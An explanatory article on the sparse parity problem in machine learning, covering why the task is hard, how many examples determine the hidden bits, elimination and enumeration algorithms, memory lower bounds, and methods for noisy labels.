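# Sparse parity as a test of learning from few examples, and why it is computationally hard

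## What the sparse parity problem is

The sparse parity problem is a standard task in machine learning and theoretical computer science. A learner receives random strings of n bits, each labelled 1 if an odd number of the bits in the same k positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner is not told which positions these are, and has to work them out from the labelled strings and then label new strings correctly. "Parity" means whether a number is odd or even, and "sparse" means that k is small compared with n.

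*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to a light bulb and n switches. Only k of the switches control the bulb, and flipping any one of those k always changes its state. The observer sees only random settings of all n switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb. If the observer could flip the switches, n flips would be enough to identify the k that control the bulb.

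The problem attracts interest because a few dozen examples often contain enough information to determine the answer, yet the training methods behind modern AI systems need far more examples, or far more steps, as k grows. These methods can solve small cases. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), where three of each string's 20 bits determine the label, an ordinary network trained on about 2,000 examples labelled every test string correctly.

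### Two ways of writing the rule

S denotes the hidden set of k positions. The bits at positions in S are called relevant, and the others irrelevant. With bits written as 0 and 1, the label is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the relevant bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Most proofs use a second notation, which replaces 0 by +1 and 1 by −1. The label then becomes a plain product of the relevant bits:

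χ_S(x) = the product of xᵢ over all positions i in S

A product of signs is −1 exactly when an odd number of the signs are −1, so the rule has not changed. The sign notation is useful because products and averages of signs are easy to handle. In both notations, inputs are drawn uniformly at random from all 2ⁿ strings, so each bit is an independent fair coin flip. In the basic version, every label is correct.

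### A case worked by hand

When n = 4 and S = {1, 3}, there are 16 possible strings, and the label is 1 when the first and third bits differ. The table lists all 16. Its last three columns are for three wrong guesses at S: {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. Each entry in these columns is +1 if the parity of the guessed bits matches the label and −1 if it does not.

| Input | Label (0/1) | Label (±1) | Guess {1} | Guess {1, 2} | Guess {1, 2, 3} |
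|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0001 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0010 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0011 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0100 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0101 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0110 | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0111 | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1000 | 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1001 | 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1010 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1011 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
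| 1100 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1101 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1110 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1111 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation of two such functions is the average of their product over all inputs. It is +1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree on exactly half the inputs. Each guess column adds up to zero, so none of these guesses is correlated with the label. The other single bits are also uncorrelated with it, because each of the four bits is 1 in exactly four of the eight strings with label 1 and four of the eight with label 0. A single bit therefore gives no information about the label, even if it is one of the two bits that determine it.

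The guess {1, 2} shows why. It shares position 1 with S, and that bit affects the guess and the label in the same way, so it cancels. The guess therefore agrees with the label only when bits 2 and 3 match, which happens in half of all strings. Adding an extra position is just as bad. The guess {1, 2, 3} contains all of S, but it agrees with the label only when bit 2 is 0, which is also half of all strings.

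To prove this in general, let T be any guess, and let D be the set of positions in exactly one of S and T.

1. χ_S(x) · χ_T(x) = χ_D(x), because every shared position contributes xᵢ · xᵢ = 1.
2. The bits are independent and each averages 0, so χ_D(x) also averages 0, unless D is empty; in that case T = S and the average is 1.

A learner who tests a guess by its correlation with the label gets no information about which guessed positions are right until all of them are. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, call this the key fact about parities.

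### Why a nearly right guess earns nothing

Accuracy is the fraction of predictions that are correct. In the example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones give an accuracy of 80%. For a two-valued label like this one, accuracy equals (1 + correlation) / 2, so zero correlation means 50% accuracy. Researchers call this chance level because it is the expected accuracy of guessing by coin flip.

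So a guess with k − 1 correct positions and one wrong one scores 50%, the same as a guess with no correct positions. In the 20-bit example, there are 1,140 ways to choose three positions. One is right, 51 have two correct positions, 408 have one, and 680 have none. All 1,139 wrong choices score at chance level. On a finite sample their scores vary, by about five percentage points either way with 100 examples, but the distribution is the same whether a wrong choice has two correct positions or none.

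Few rules behave like this. If the label were instead the majority vote of the same three bits, each relevant bit would agree with it 75% of the time and each irrelevant bit 50%, so counting agreements would soon identify all three. With parity, knowing only some of the relevant bits does not help predict the label. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) states that parities are uncorrelated with every strict subset of the coordinates, so a successful learner has to identify all the relevant variables.

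### The learners and how researchers score them

In machine learning, a learner trains on one set of examples, the training set, and is then tested on examples it has not seen, the test set. Training accuracy and test accuracy are the shares of each set that it gets right. Both sets normally come from the same source of random examples. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, says this "train-and-test" arrangement rests on the same intuition as Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning, which is that experience may only be useful in surroundings like those in which the learner acquired it.

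The learners that matter most here are neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The two-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a simple design that can learn parities. It feeds all n bits to one row of neurons and combines their outputs into a single number, whose sign is the predicted label. The network's width is the number of neurons in that row.

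Training usually means gradient descent. Each step measures the network's error on a batch of examples, computes how that error would change if each parameter rose slightly (the gradient), and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The gradient is an average over the batch. When the batches are drawn at random, the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Barak and colleagues trained networks on sparse parities with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. The averaging matters for parity because a larger batch brings the averages closer to those over all inputs, where every wrong guess has zero correlation with the label.

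A transformer is a neural network built for sequences. It treats its input as a series of tokens and mixes information between positions using an operation called attention, whose weights depend on the tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and usually one bit in sparse parity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, gives the same strings to an MLP and a transformer. The MLP takes the whole string at once as a list of numbers, while the transformer takes one token per bit and answers at the last position. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison with n = 40 and k = 3, using an MLP of 1,000 neurons and a one-block transformer in which an extra token gathers information from the 40 bits.

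Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mostly much larger transformers. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines such a model as one that generates text by predicting the next token from patterns in large datasets. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a particular use. A language model can be fine-tuned on labelled strings from a sparse parity problem, or it can be given the problem as a puzzle in its prompt, which it may reason about.

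### Full parity, juntas and marked positions

Several tasks with similar names pose different problems, and results about one often do not carry over to another.

In full parity all n bits count, so there is only one such function for each n and no subset to find. The task can still be hard for a network, for other reasons. As Servedio recounts, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in the 1960s that no polynomial of degree below n in the bits has the right sign on every input. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved that whether gradient descent succeeds can depend on the starting weights. A two-layer ReLU network learns full parity in a moderate number of steps if each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution instead, gradient descent with a little added noise does no better than chance.

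Dense parities, in which k grows with n, lie between the sparse and full cases. Paren's experiments use dense parities where half of the bits count, so the length of the string determines both n and k.

A junta is more general than a parity. *Learning symmetric k-juntas in time n^o(k)* defines a variable as relevant if at least one pair of inputs that differ only in that variable have different labels, and a k-junta as a function with at most k relevant variables. Every sparse parity is a junta in which flipping a relevant bit changes the label on every input, not just on some.

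Servedio's example of a 3-junta on 1,000 bits makes the difference concrete. If bit 1 is 1, the output is the opposite of bit 375; if bit 1 is 0, the output is bit 888. In the ±1 notation this is

½·x₈₈₈ − ½·x₃₇₅ + ½·x₁·x₈₈₈ + ½·x₁·x₃₇₅

Each coefficient is the function's correlation with the corresponding parity. Bit 888 alone therefore agrees with the output 75% of the time, and bit 375 alone disagrees with it 75% of the time. A learner can detect these two relevant bits individually and find the third by considering pairs. Any function of n bits has exactly one such expansion as a weighted sum of parities. A k-bit parity is the extreme case, with all its weight on a single term and none on terms with fewer bits.

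The general junta problem remains difficult because it includes such cases. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) credits Avrim Blum and Pat Langley with posing it in 1994, as a model of learning among many irrelevant features. Trying every subset of k variables takes time that grows roughly as nᵏ, and the best algorithms that paper cites for uniformly random inputs reduce the exponent only to about 0.6k.

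Other experiments show the learner which positions count. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) alternates the bits with extra tokens and identifies the relevant positions in the input itself, which it notes is a departure from the standard task. The learner then only has to compute the parity of the bits at those positions, not search for them. This is a reasonable test of whether a model copes with longer inputs, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can discover a hidden rule.

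### Why researchers use it as a test

Paren gives the usual reasons for choosing parities: they are simple, theorists have studied them thoroughly, they are provably hard to learn, and an experimenter can easily control how hard. Because the experimenter chooses S, they can also check whether a trained network relies on the right bits, as well as whether its labels are correct. With photographs or medical records, the experimenter usually doesn't know which parts of the input the network should rely on.

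The difficulty depends on n and k. There are 1,140 possible subsets for n = 20 and k = 3, and 9,880 for n = 40 and k = 3. There are about 17 trillion for n = 100 and k = 10, one of the settings used in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). The rule is no more complicated in the larger cases and can still be stated in one sentence. A learner that fails on them does so because it has more subsets to search and gets no partial credit for one that is partly right.

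Sparse parity also makes it easy to tell memorising from learning. Singhal and colleagues trained a small language model on 100,000 examples with k = 10, at string lengths from 20 to 100. Training accuracy reached 100% at every length, but test accuracy stayed between 49% and 54%, so the model had memorised its examples without finding a rule. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) uses sparse parity for this reason, to study networks that first memorise and only much later generalise.

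In very small problems, a method can score above 50% on test strings without finding S. With n = 20, k = 3 and 2,000 stored examples, copying the label of the most similar stored string would give about 67% accuracy by direct calculation, because similar strings often share all three relevant bits. The figure falls to about 56% at n = 40, and it is barely above 50% at n = 100 and k = 10. A test score near 100% is therefore strong evidence that a network has found S, while a score somewhat above 50% on a small instance is only weak evidence.

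Edelman and colleagues use parity as a proxy for tables of real data. Such data rarely look like random bits, but the researchers argue that they often share parity's main feature, a label that depends abruptly on a few columns among many. With parity, unlike with real tables, anyone can also calculate beforehand how many examples suffice to single out S, and so tell whether a learner that fails had too little data or had enough and could not use it.

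## How few examples determine the answer, and how to compute it

A wrong subset agrees with the label on half of all strings, so the chance that it fits m independent random examples is 1 in 2ᵐ.

### Counting the examples

Let N be the number of subsets of size k, written (n choose k). All but one are wrong, so after m examples an average of (N − 1) / 2ᵐ wrong subsets still fit. This average falls to about 1 when m = log₂ N, and each further example halves it.

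For n = 20 and k = 3, N is 1,140 and log₂ N is about 10. Ten examples leave 1.1 wrong subsets on average. Twenty leave about 0.001, so S is the only subset consistent with the examples in roughly 999 draws out of 1,000. For n = 100 and k = 10, N is about 1.7 × 10¹³ and log₂ N is 44, and 54 examples are enough to reduce the average to about 0.001 again. The small language model that Singhal and colleagues trained on this problem had nearly 2,000 times as many examples and still performed no better than chance.

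No method can reliably find S with many fewer examples. Each label is a single bit, so m labels can distinguish at most 2ᵐ subsets. With n = 20 and k = 3, there are 1,140 possible subsets, but nine examples can distinguish at most 512. If every subset is equally likely, even an ideal learner then finds S less than half the time.

The number of examples needed grows slowly with the length of the strings, n. Log₂ N is k·log₂(n/k) plus at most 1.44k, so doubling n adds only about k examples. Theorists write this as O(k log n), where the O leaves out constant factors. In general, a learner that picks any rule fitting its data from a finite list needs examples in proportion to the logarithm of the list's length. This usually guarantees only an approximately correct rule, but an approximately correct parity is exactly correct, because any two different parities disagree on half of all strings (Bhattacharyya,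 Gadekar and Rajgopal, 2015, *On learning k-parities with and without noise*).

### Trying every subset

The simplest solver, enumeration, follows the counting argument directly.

1. Collect about log₂ N + 10 examples.
2. Take a subset of size k and compute its parity on the first example. If the result differs from the label, discard the subset. If it matches, go on to the next example.
3. Do this for every subset of size k, and return the one that fits all the examples.

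Each check is quick, since a wrong subset fails after two examples on average. The running time therefore depends mainly on the number of subsets. A computer that tests a billion subsets per second would finish the search in about a microsecond for n = 20, k = 3 and in just under five hours for n = 100, k = 10. For n = 1,000 and k = 10 there are 2.6 × 10²³ subsets, and the search would take about eight million years, even though 88 examples are enough to determine the answer.

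### Solving equations instead

A learner can avoid the search by treating the examples as equations. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. With bits written as 0 and 1, the label is the sum of the sᵢ over all positions where the string has a 1, using the rule 1 + 1 = 0. The numbers 0 and 1 with this rule form the two-element field, written GF(2) or F₂. Each example is a linear equation over this field in the n unknowns s₁ to sₙ. Gaussian elimination solves these equations by adding one to another to cancel unknowns. Klivans and Servedio, in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, credit Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth with applying the method to parities.

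The earlier case with n = 4 and S = {1, 3} shows how it works. Suppose the learner sees four of the 16 strings:

| Example | Equation | After cancelling s₁ | After cancelling s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1101, label 1 | s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 1 | s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 1 | s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 1 |
| 0110, label 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 1010, label 0 | s₁ + s₃ = 0 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 | s₄ = 0 |
| 0101, label 0 | s₂ + s₄ = 0 | s₂ + s₄ = 0 | s₃ + s₄ = 1 |

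The learner adds the first equation to the third to cancel s₁, then adds the second equation to the third and fourth to cancel s₂. The last column now gives the unknowns one at a time: s₄ = 0, so s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0, so s₁ = 1. The relevant positions are 1 and 3.

Solving m equations in n unknowns takes time proportional to m·n², according to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026). With n = 1,000 and about as many equations, that is roughly a billion elementary steps, or about a second at the speed assumed above. The running time does not depend on the number of relevant bits. The method needs correct labels, because a single wrong one usually makes the equations contradict each other. It also needs to use each example exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts it with gradient-based learning and other methods that use only averages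 over many examples and can miss the constraint an individual example imposes.

Elimination doesn't use the fact that S is small, so it has to single out S from all 2ⁿ subsets, not just those of size k. The counting argument then gives about n examples, or n + 10 for the same assurance as before. With n + 1 random equations, the solution is unique only about 58% of the time. This is the product (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16)⋯, where each factor is the chance that one more column of bits is independent of the earlier ones.

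Without the fourth example in the table, there are too few equations to determine the subset on their own, and two subsets fit, {1, 3} and {2}. Ordinary elimination leaves s₃ undetermined, and a program that sets undetermined unknowns to 0 will wrongly return {2}. A learner who knew that k = 2 would choose {1, 3} without another example.

### Between k log n examples and n

Enumeration needs few examples but takes time that grows as nᵏ, while elimination is fast but needs about n examples. Theorists call a method attribute-efficient if it runs in time polynomial in n and needs a number of examples polynomial only in k and log n. To motivate this goal, Klivans and Servedio give the example of a vocabulary that may contain 100,000 words while the definition of a new word uses a dozen, so a learner should need closer to a dozen examples than 100,000.

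Their own algorithm for parities goes part of the way, by guessing where S lies and then eliminating:

1. Choose n^(1−1/k) positions at random and assume that S lies entirely among them, which sets every other unknown to 0.
2. Solve the equations for the remaining unknowns.
3. If the equations contradict each other, choose again.

A guess contains all of S with probability about 1/n, so the learner needs about n guesses on average. It can reuse the same examples for every guess, and Klivans and Servedio prove that O(n^(1−1/k) log n) of them are enough. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, each guess covers 100 positions and about one guess in 1,030 succeeds. By the counting argument, 120 examples would suffice, compared with about 1,010 for plain elimination.

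The saving shrinks as k grows. With k = 10, each guess has to cover about 500 of the 1,000 positions. Smaller guesses would need fewer examples but succeed far less often. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a systematic way to make this trade-off, by Buhrman, García-Soriano and Matsliah. It divides the positions into t blocks, tries every choice of k blocks and runs elimination on each choice. This is plain elimination when t = k and enumeration when t = n. Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead use overlapping random collections of blocks, which cuts the running time by a factor exponential in k and needs about the same number of examples.

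Another improvement, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute to Daniel Spielman, roughly halves the exponent of the running time while keeping the number of examples at O(k log n). S can be split into two halves of k/2 positions each, whose parities add up to the label on every example. A learner can therefore compute the parity of every subset of size k/2 on each example, then look for two subsets whose parities add up to the labels. For n = 100 and k = 10, this means about 75 million subsets of size 5 instead of 17 trillion of size 10.

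The table applies these methods to n = 1,000 and k = 10. Each number of examples is calculated directly and leaves about 0.001 wrong answers on average.

| Method | Examples | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Try every subset | 88 | 2.6 × 10²³ subsets |
| Match two halves | 88 | 8.3 × 10¹² half-size subsets, kept in memory |
| Guess 100 positions, then eliminate | 144 | about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ systems of 100 unknowns |
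| Guess 500 positions, then eliminate | 520 | about 1,070 systems of 500 unknowns |
| Eliminate directly | 1,010 | one system of 1,000 unknowns |

Here k is about log₂ n, and at that size the known fast methods save few examples. The algorithm of Klivans and Servedio shrinks the system by a factor of n^(1/k), which is 2 when k = log₂ n, so the number of examples still grows in proportion to n. Klivans and Servedio left this case as a challenge. Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, write that they know of no polynomial-time algorithm for k = log n that uses o(n) correctly labelled examples, a number that grows more slowly than n. They add that compressed sensing techniques, which recover sparse solutions from few equations in ordinary arithmetic, do not help over F₂. In ordinary arithmetic the label would be the number of relevant 1s, and each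 relevant bit would be correlated with it.

Nobody has proved that a fast method that needs few examples is impossible, but there is evidence that finding one would be hard. *Attribute-Efficient and Non-adaptive Learning of Parities and DNF Expressions* (Feldman, 2007) proved that attribute-efficient learning of parities from uniformly random inputs is equivalent to an old open problem in coding theory, decoding certain random codes when there are few errors. S corresponds to the set of positions where the message was corrupted in transmission, and each label corresponds to the result of one check on the received message.

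*On the hardness of learning sparse parities* shows that finding a solution with k positions is W[1]-hard in the worst case, where an adversary may choose the equations, even if there are only O(k log n) of them. This is strong evidence against any algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of n multiplied by some function of k. Random equations could still be easier. The question remains open, and *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) lists among its unsolved problems whether its own parity-fitting algorithm can be made attribute-efficient.

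### How much a learner must remember

Elimination has to store its equations, which takes about n² bits of memory. Ran Raz proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016) that a learner facing an arbitrary subset needs either n²/25 bits of memory or a number of examples exponential in n.

Kol, Raz and Tal (2016), in *Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities*, extended the result to small subsets. Their learner knows k, receives a stream of random examples one at a time, and may compute for as long as it likes between them. Only its memory and the number of examples are limited. They proved two bounds, in which Ω(k) means at least some constant times k:

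- For k up to n/2, the learner needs either Ω(n·k) bits of memory or 2^Ω(k) examples.
- For k up to n^0.9, it needs either Ω(n·k^0.99) bits of memory or k^Ω(k) examples.

When k grows faster than log n / log log n, a learner with memory proportional to n, enough to hold some fixed number of examples, needs a number of examples that grows faster than any polynomial in n. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it gives no figure for a particular case such as n = 20.

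The proof treats the learner as a network of memory states. Kol and colleagues show that any such learner can be imitated by one that stores a set of linear equations about S in each state. If the learner has too few states, it is very unlikely to reach one with enough equations to reveal the answer.

They also describe a learner that comes close to the bound. It guesses a small set of positions that might contain S and stores only those bits of each example. It then finds a candidate for S that fits the stored bits and tests it on fresh examples. If the candidate fails, the learner starts again. Reducing the number of stored positions by a factor of t reduces the memory by the same factor, but the learner must make about tᵏ guesses, each with new examples.

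Garg, Raz and Tal (2017), in *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning*, proved the same kind of bound even for learners that only have to predict slightly better than chance. The known bounds are weaker for learners that go through the examples more than once, so extra passes may help. For arbitrary subsets, *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) cites a result that a learner making two passes needs 2^Ω(√n) examples if its memory grows more slowly than n^1.5.

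These theorems do not explain why parity is hard for ordinary neural networks to learn. A network trained on a stream of fresh examples fits the model, with its parameters as its memory, but it usually has plenty of memory. The 1,000-neuron MLP described earlier, for n = 40 and k = 3, has 40,000 first-layer weights, while n·k is only 120.

### A comparison at n = 20 and k = 3

On small problems even slow methods finish quickly, so it is easy to run many of them side by side. The Sutro Group, a study group interested in energy-efficient learning, set its members the case n = 20, k = 3, with targets of 90% test accuracy and less than two seconds for training and testing. The Sutro Group's *Sparse Parity* (2026), dated March, covers 34 experiments. AI agents did most of the work. A person chose the first 16 experiments one after another for an agent to carry out, and 17 agents then ran one experiment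 each in parallel. Some of the results were:

| Method | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | 100% | 509 microseconds |
| Correlation of every subset with the label | 100% | 0.009 s |
| Testing random subsets | 100% | 0.011 s |
| Neural network with tuned SGD | 99–100% | 0.12 s |
| Equilibrium propagation | 60.8% | 93.8 s |
| Hebbian learning | 56% | about 1 s |
| Target propagation | 54.5% | about 1 s |
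| Predictive coding | 51.2% | timed out |

The last four are local learning rules, which adjust each weight using signals from nearby neurons instead of a gradient computed through the whole network. The group attributes all four failures to such rules relying on correlations between the label and single bits or pairs of bits, which don't exist when k = 3. This explanation is convincing for Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The evidence from equilibrium propagation and target propagation is weaker, because the agents also found ordinary training faults there, such as neurons stuck at constant values.

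The times are rough, and the group notes that most of the 509 microseconds went on setting up arrays, not on elimination. The network's result also depended heavily on its settings, and an earlier version with a step size five times larger had stayed at 54%. The group gives inconsistent figures for the network's training data, with 500 examples in the comparison but 10,000 in its write-up of the elimination test, *Experiment exp_gf2* (Sutro Group, 2026).

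Influence estimation, which ranked second in the group's ranking, solves an easier problem. It flips each bit of a string in turn and checks whether the label changes, so it needs labels for strings it chooses. Klivans and Servedio note that attribute-efficient learning is easier in this setting, and cite a polynomial-time method that needs only O(k log n) chosen examples. So few are enough because two strings with different labels must differ in at least one relevant position. The learner can find such a position with about log₂ n chosen examples by repeatedly halving the set of differences, which it could not do with random examples alone.

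A system of 21 random equations in 20 unknowns has a unique solution only about 58% of the time, and the counting argument puts the minimum number of examples near 10. The elimination write-up is therefore also wrong to claim that 21 equations have a unique solution and that 21 is the smallest number of examples that could work. The group's runs succeeded with 19 examples in all three trials at k = 3, which would be impossible if the method needed a unique solution. The program sets undetermined unknowns to 0, which gives the right answer whenever those positions lie outside S. With one undetermined position, the chance of that is 85% for k = 3 but only 50% for k = 10. With 21 examples, the program succeeded in all three trials at k = 3, two at k = 7 and one at k = 10, which fits this pattern, though three trials per setting is very few.

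The differences between the methods grew on longer strings. At n = 50 and k = 3, elimination used 51 examples and took 2.1 milliseconds, while the network, trained directly on strings of that length, stayed at 54%. Correlating every subset with the label still worked at n = 200 and k = 3, but it took 10.8 seconds to check 1.3 million subsets.

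## What changes when some labels are wrong

Gaussian elimination came first in the Sutro Group's comparison because every label was correct. In the noisy version of the problem, each label has the same probability of being wrong, the noise rate η (eta). Errors are independent of the string and of the other labels. Theorists call finding S in such data "learning sparse parities with noise" (LSPN).

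Moderate noise makes little difference to the number of examples a learner needs. The parity of S now matches the label on a fraction 1 − η of strings instead of all of them, while every wrong subset still matches on half. For n = 100 and k = 3, there are 161,700 subsets. With η = 0.1 and 100 examples, S matches about 90 labels and the best-matching wrong subset matches about 72. With η = 0.25, S matches about 75, which is too close to 72 to identify S reliably. With 200 examples, S matches about 150 and the best-matching wrong subset about 131, so the gap is clear.

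Enumeration still works, but the learner has to score every subset on all the examples and keep the best, because a single mismatch no longer rules a subset out. For n = 100, k = 3 and 200 examples, that means about 32 million comparisons, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

### Why elimination breaks down

Suppose that in the earlier example, with n = 4 and S = {1, 3}, the fourth string, 0101, has the wrong label, 1 instead of 0. The last equation becomes s₂ + s₄ = 1, and the same cancelling steps give s₄ = 0, s₃ = 0, s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 0. The learner returns {2}, which is wrong about three of the four positions, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Extra equations would produce a contradiction, but they would not show which label caused it.

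One remedy is to draw a batch of n examples, solve the equations, and test the answer on further examples, starting again unless it matches far more than half of the labels. All n labels in a batch are correct with probability (1 − η)ⁿ. For n = 100, that is one batch in 37,600 at η = 0.1 and one in 3.1 trillion at η = 0.25. Only 29% of batches of exactly 100 equations have a unique solution, so the learner needs about 130,000 batches on average at η = 0.1 and 11 trillion at η = 0.25.

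At η = 0.1, the number of batches is close to the number of subsets that enumeration tests at k = 3, which is 161,700. Enumeration is still far faster, because solving 100 equations takes about a million elementary steps and scoring a subset takes a few hundred. At η = 0.25, elimination is impractical. For k = 10 there are 17 trillion subsets, but the number of batches stays the same because elimination doesn't depend on k, so repeated elimination is the better choice at η = 0.1.

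According to Chen and colleagues, repeated elimination takes roughly e^(ηn) time. They know of no faster algorithm for dense parities when η is well below 1/log n.

### Adding fewer equations together

Wrong labels harm elimination so much because it adds many equations, and each addition makes the resulting label less reliable. If single labels have correlation 1 − 2η with the truth, a sum of j labels has correlation (1 − 2η)ʲ. At η = 0.1, a sum of eight labels is still right 58% of the time, but a sum of 50 is right only 50.0007% of the time, which is too close to chance to be useful in practice.

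Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a way to cancel unknowns with far fewer additions, at the price of far more examples. For n = 100 their method could run as follows:

1. Divide the 100 positions into four blocks of 25.
2. Sort the examples into groups that have identical bits in the first block. There are 2²⁵ possible groups, or about 34 million.
3. In each group, pick one example, add it to all the others and discard it. The first block of every remaining example is now all zeros.
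4. Do the same for the second and third blocks. Each remaining equation is a sum of eight original examples and involves only the last 25 positions.
5. Find the equations that involve just one position. Each is a vote on whether that position belongs to S, and a majority of enough votes gives the answer.
6. Repeat with the blocks in a different order to settle the other positions.

This takes more than 100 million examples, since each round discards one from every group. With the best block size and a constant noise rate, both the time and the number of examples grow as 2^(O(n/log n)). *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the method as much faster than brute force but still far from polynomial. Chen and colleagues also cite a version by Vadim Lyubashevsky that needs only polynomially many examples but takes 2^(O(n/log log n)) time.

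The method is designed for dense parities and does not take advantage of a small S. For n = 100 and k = 3, trying all the subsets takes much less computation.

### Using the fact that S is small

The method of matching two halves of S relies on exact matches, which sorting finds quickly. With noise, the two halves match the labels on only a fraction 1 − η of the examples, so the learner has to find one pair that nearly matches among many that don't. Theorists call this the light-bulb problem. Comparing every pair would take more work than enumeration. For n = 100 and k = 10, the subsets of size 5 form 2.8 × 10¹⁵ pairs, about 160 times the number of subsets that enumeration tests.

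Gregory Valiant found the first algorithm that beats enumeration at a constant noise rate. It combines examples so that the bits of the new inputs are slightly biased. When each bit averages exactly zero, the parity of only part of S is uncorrelated with the label. The bias creates a weak correlation, so the learner can search for smaller sets, using fast matrix multiplication to compute many correlations at once. Karppa and colleagues later reached about the same running time with fewer examples by matching halves. Chen and colleagues give both running times as about (n/k)^(0.8k). The 0.8 is about a third of the matrix multiplication exponent, which cannot be less than 2, so faster matrix multiplication could lower it only to about 0.67.

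When noise is low, a learner can do better by combining elimination with a guess about where S lies. Chen and colleagues presented such an algorithm in 2025. It resembles Klivans and Servedio's method for correct labels, which makes a similar guess.

1. Choose q = k/η positions at random and assume that S lies entirely among them.
2. Draw q + 25 examples from a stored pool of about 100q, and solve the equations for those q unknowns. The 25 spare equations make the solution unique at least 99% of the time.
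3. If there is a solution with at most k positions, test it on a separate set of examples. Accept it if it matches at least three quarters of the labels.
4. Otherwise draw another batch from the pool. After about e^(1.08k) failed batches, choose new positions.

Increasing q raises the probability that the chosen positions contain all of S, which is about (q/n)ᵏ, but lowers the probability that the batch is free of errors, which is about e^(−ηq). The product of the two is largest at q = k/η. The running time is then about (ηn/k)ᵏ, apart from a constant raised to the power k and the cost of solving the equations.

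For n = 1,000, k = 10 and η = 0.02, q is 500. About one in 1,070 choices of positions contains S, and about one in 24,400 batches of 500 has no wrong labels. Ignoring the spare equations, the learner therefore expects to solve about 26 million systems. Elimination on all 1,000 positions would require solving about 590 million systems, each with eight times as much work.

The algorithm is faster than earlier ones when η is between k/n and √(k/n) (1% and 10% in this example). It needs k/η + k log(n/k) examples, up to a constant factor, and a polynomial amount of memory, which is much less memory than the earlier sparse methods need. With small changes, it also works when an adversary chooses which labels are wrong, as long as the fraction of wrong labels is at most η.

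The table gives the approximate running times, leaving out smaller factors.

| Method | Noise rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every subset | any | (n/k)ᵏ |
| Repeat elimination until a batch is clean | low | e^(ηn) |
| Cancel block by block | constant | 2^(O(n/log n)) |
| Match two halves | low | at least (n/k)^(k/2) |
| Biased examples or light-bulb matching | constant | (n/k)^(0.8k) |
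| Guess k/η positions, then eliminate | k/n to √(k/n) | (ηn/k)ᵏ |
| Guess k log k positions, then cancel block by block | constant | (n/(k log k))ᵏ |

The last row shows another algorithm by Chen and colleagues. It improves on enumeration by a factor of log k in the base, and the number of examples it needs is exponential in k.

### The belief that nᵏ is close to the best possible

At a constant noise rate, with k much smaller than n, every known algorithm still takes time n raised to some constant multiple of k. Many theorists conjecture that LSPN requires time n^(Ω(k)), meaning that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to k.

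The conjecture is supported partly by failed attempts to refute it. In *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions*, Beretta (2025) lists about n^(0.8k) as the best known running time and describes finding an algorithm that runs in time n^(k/log k) for every k as a major open problem. Such an algorithm would refute the conjecture as stated, so not everyone regards the exact form of the exponent as settled.

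There is also a proof for learners that can only make statistical queries, which are requests for averages over examples, answered with some error. Beretta credits Michael Kearns with showing that these learners need on the order of nᵏ queries. This is weaker evidence about learners in general, because elimination and the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman both use individual examples, and both beat the corresponding bound for dense parities.

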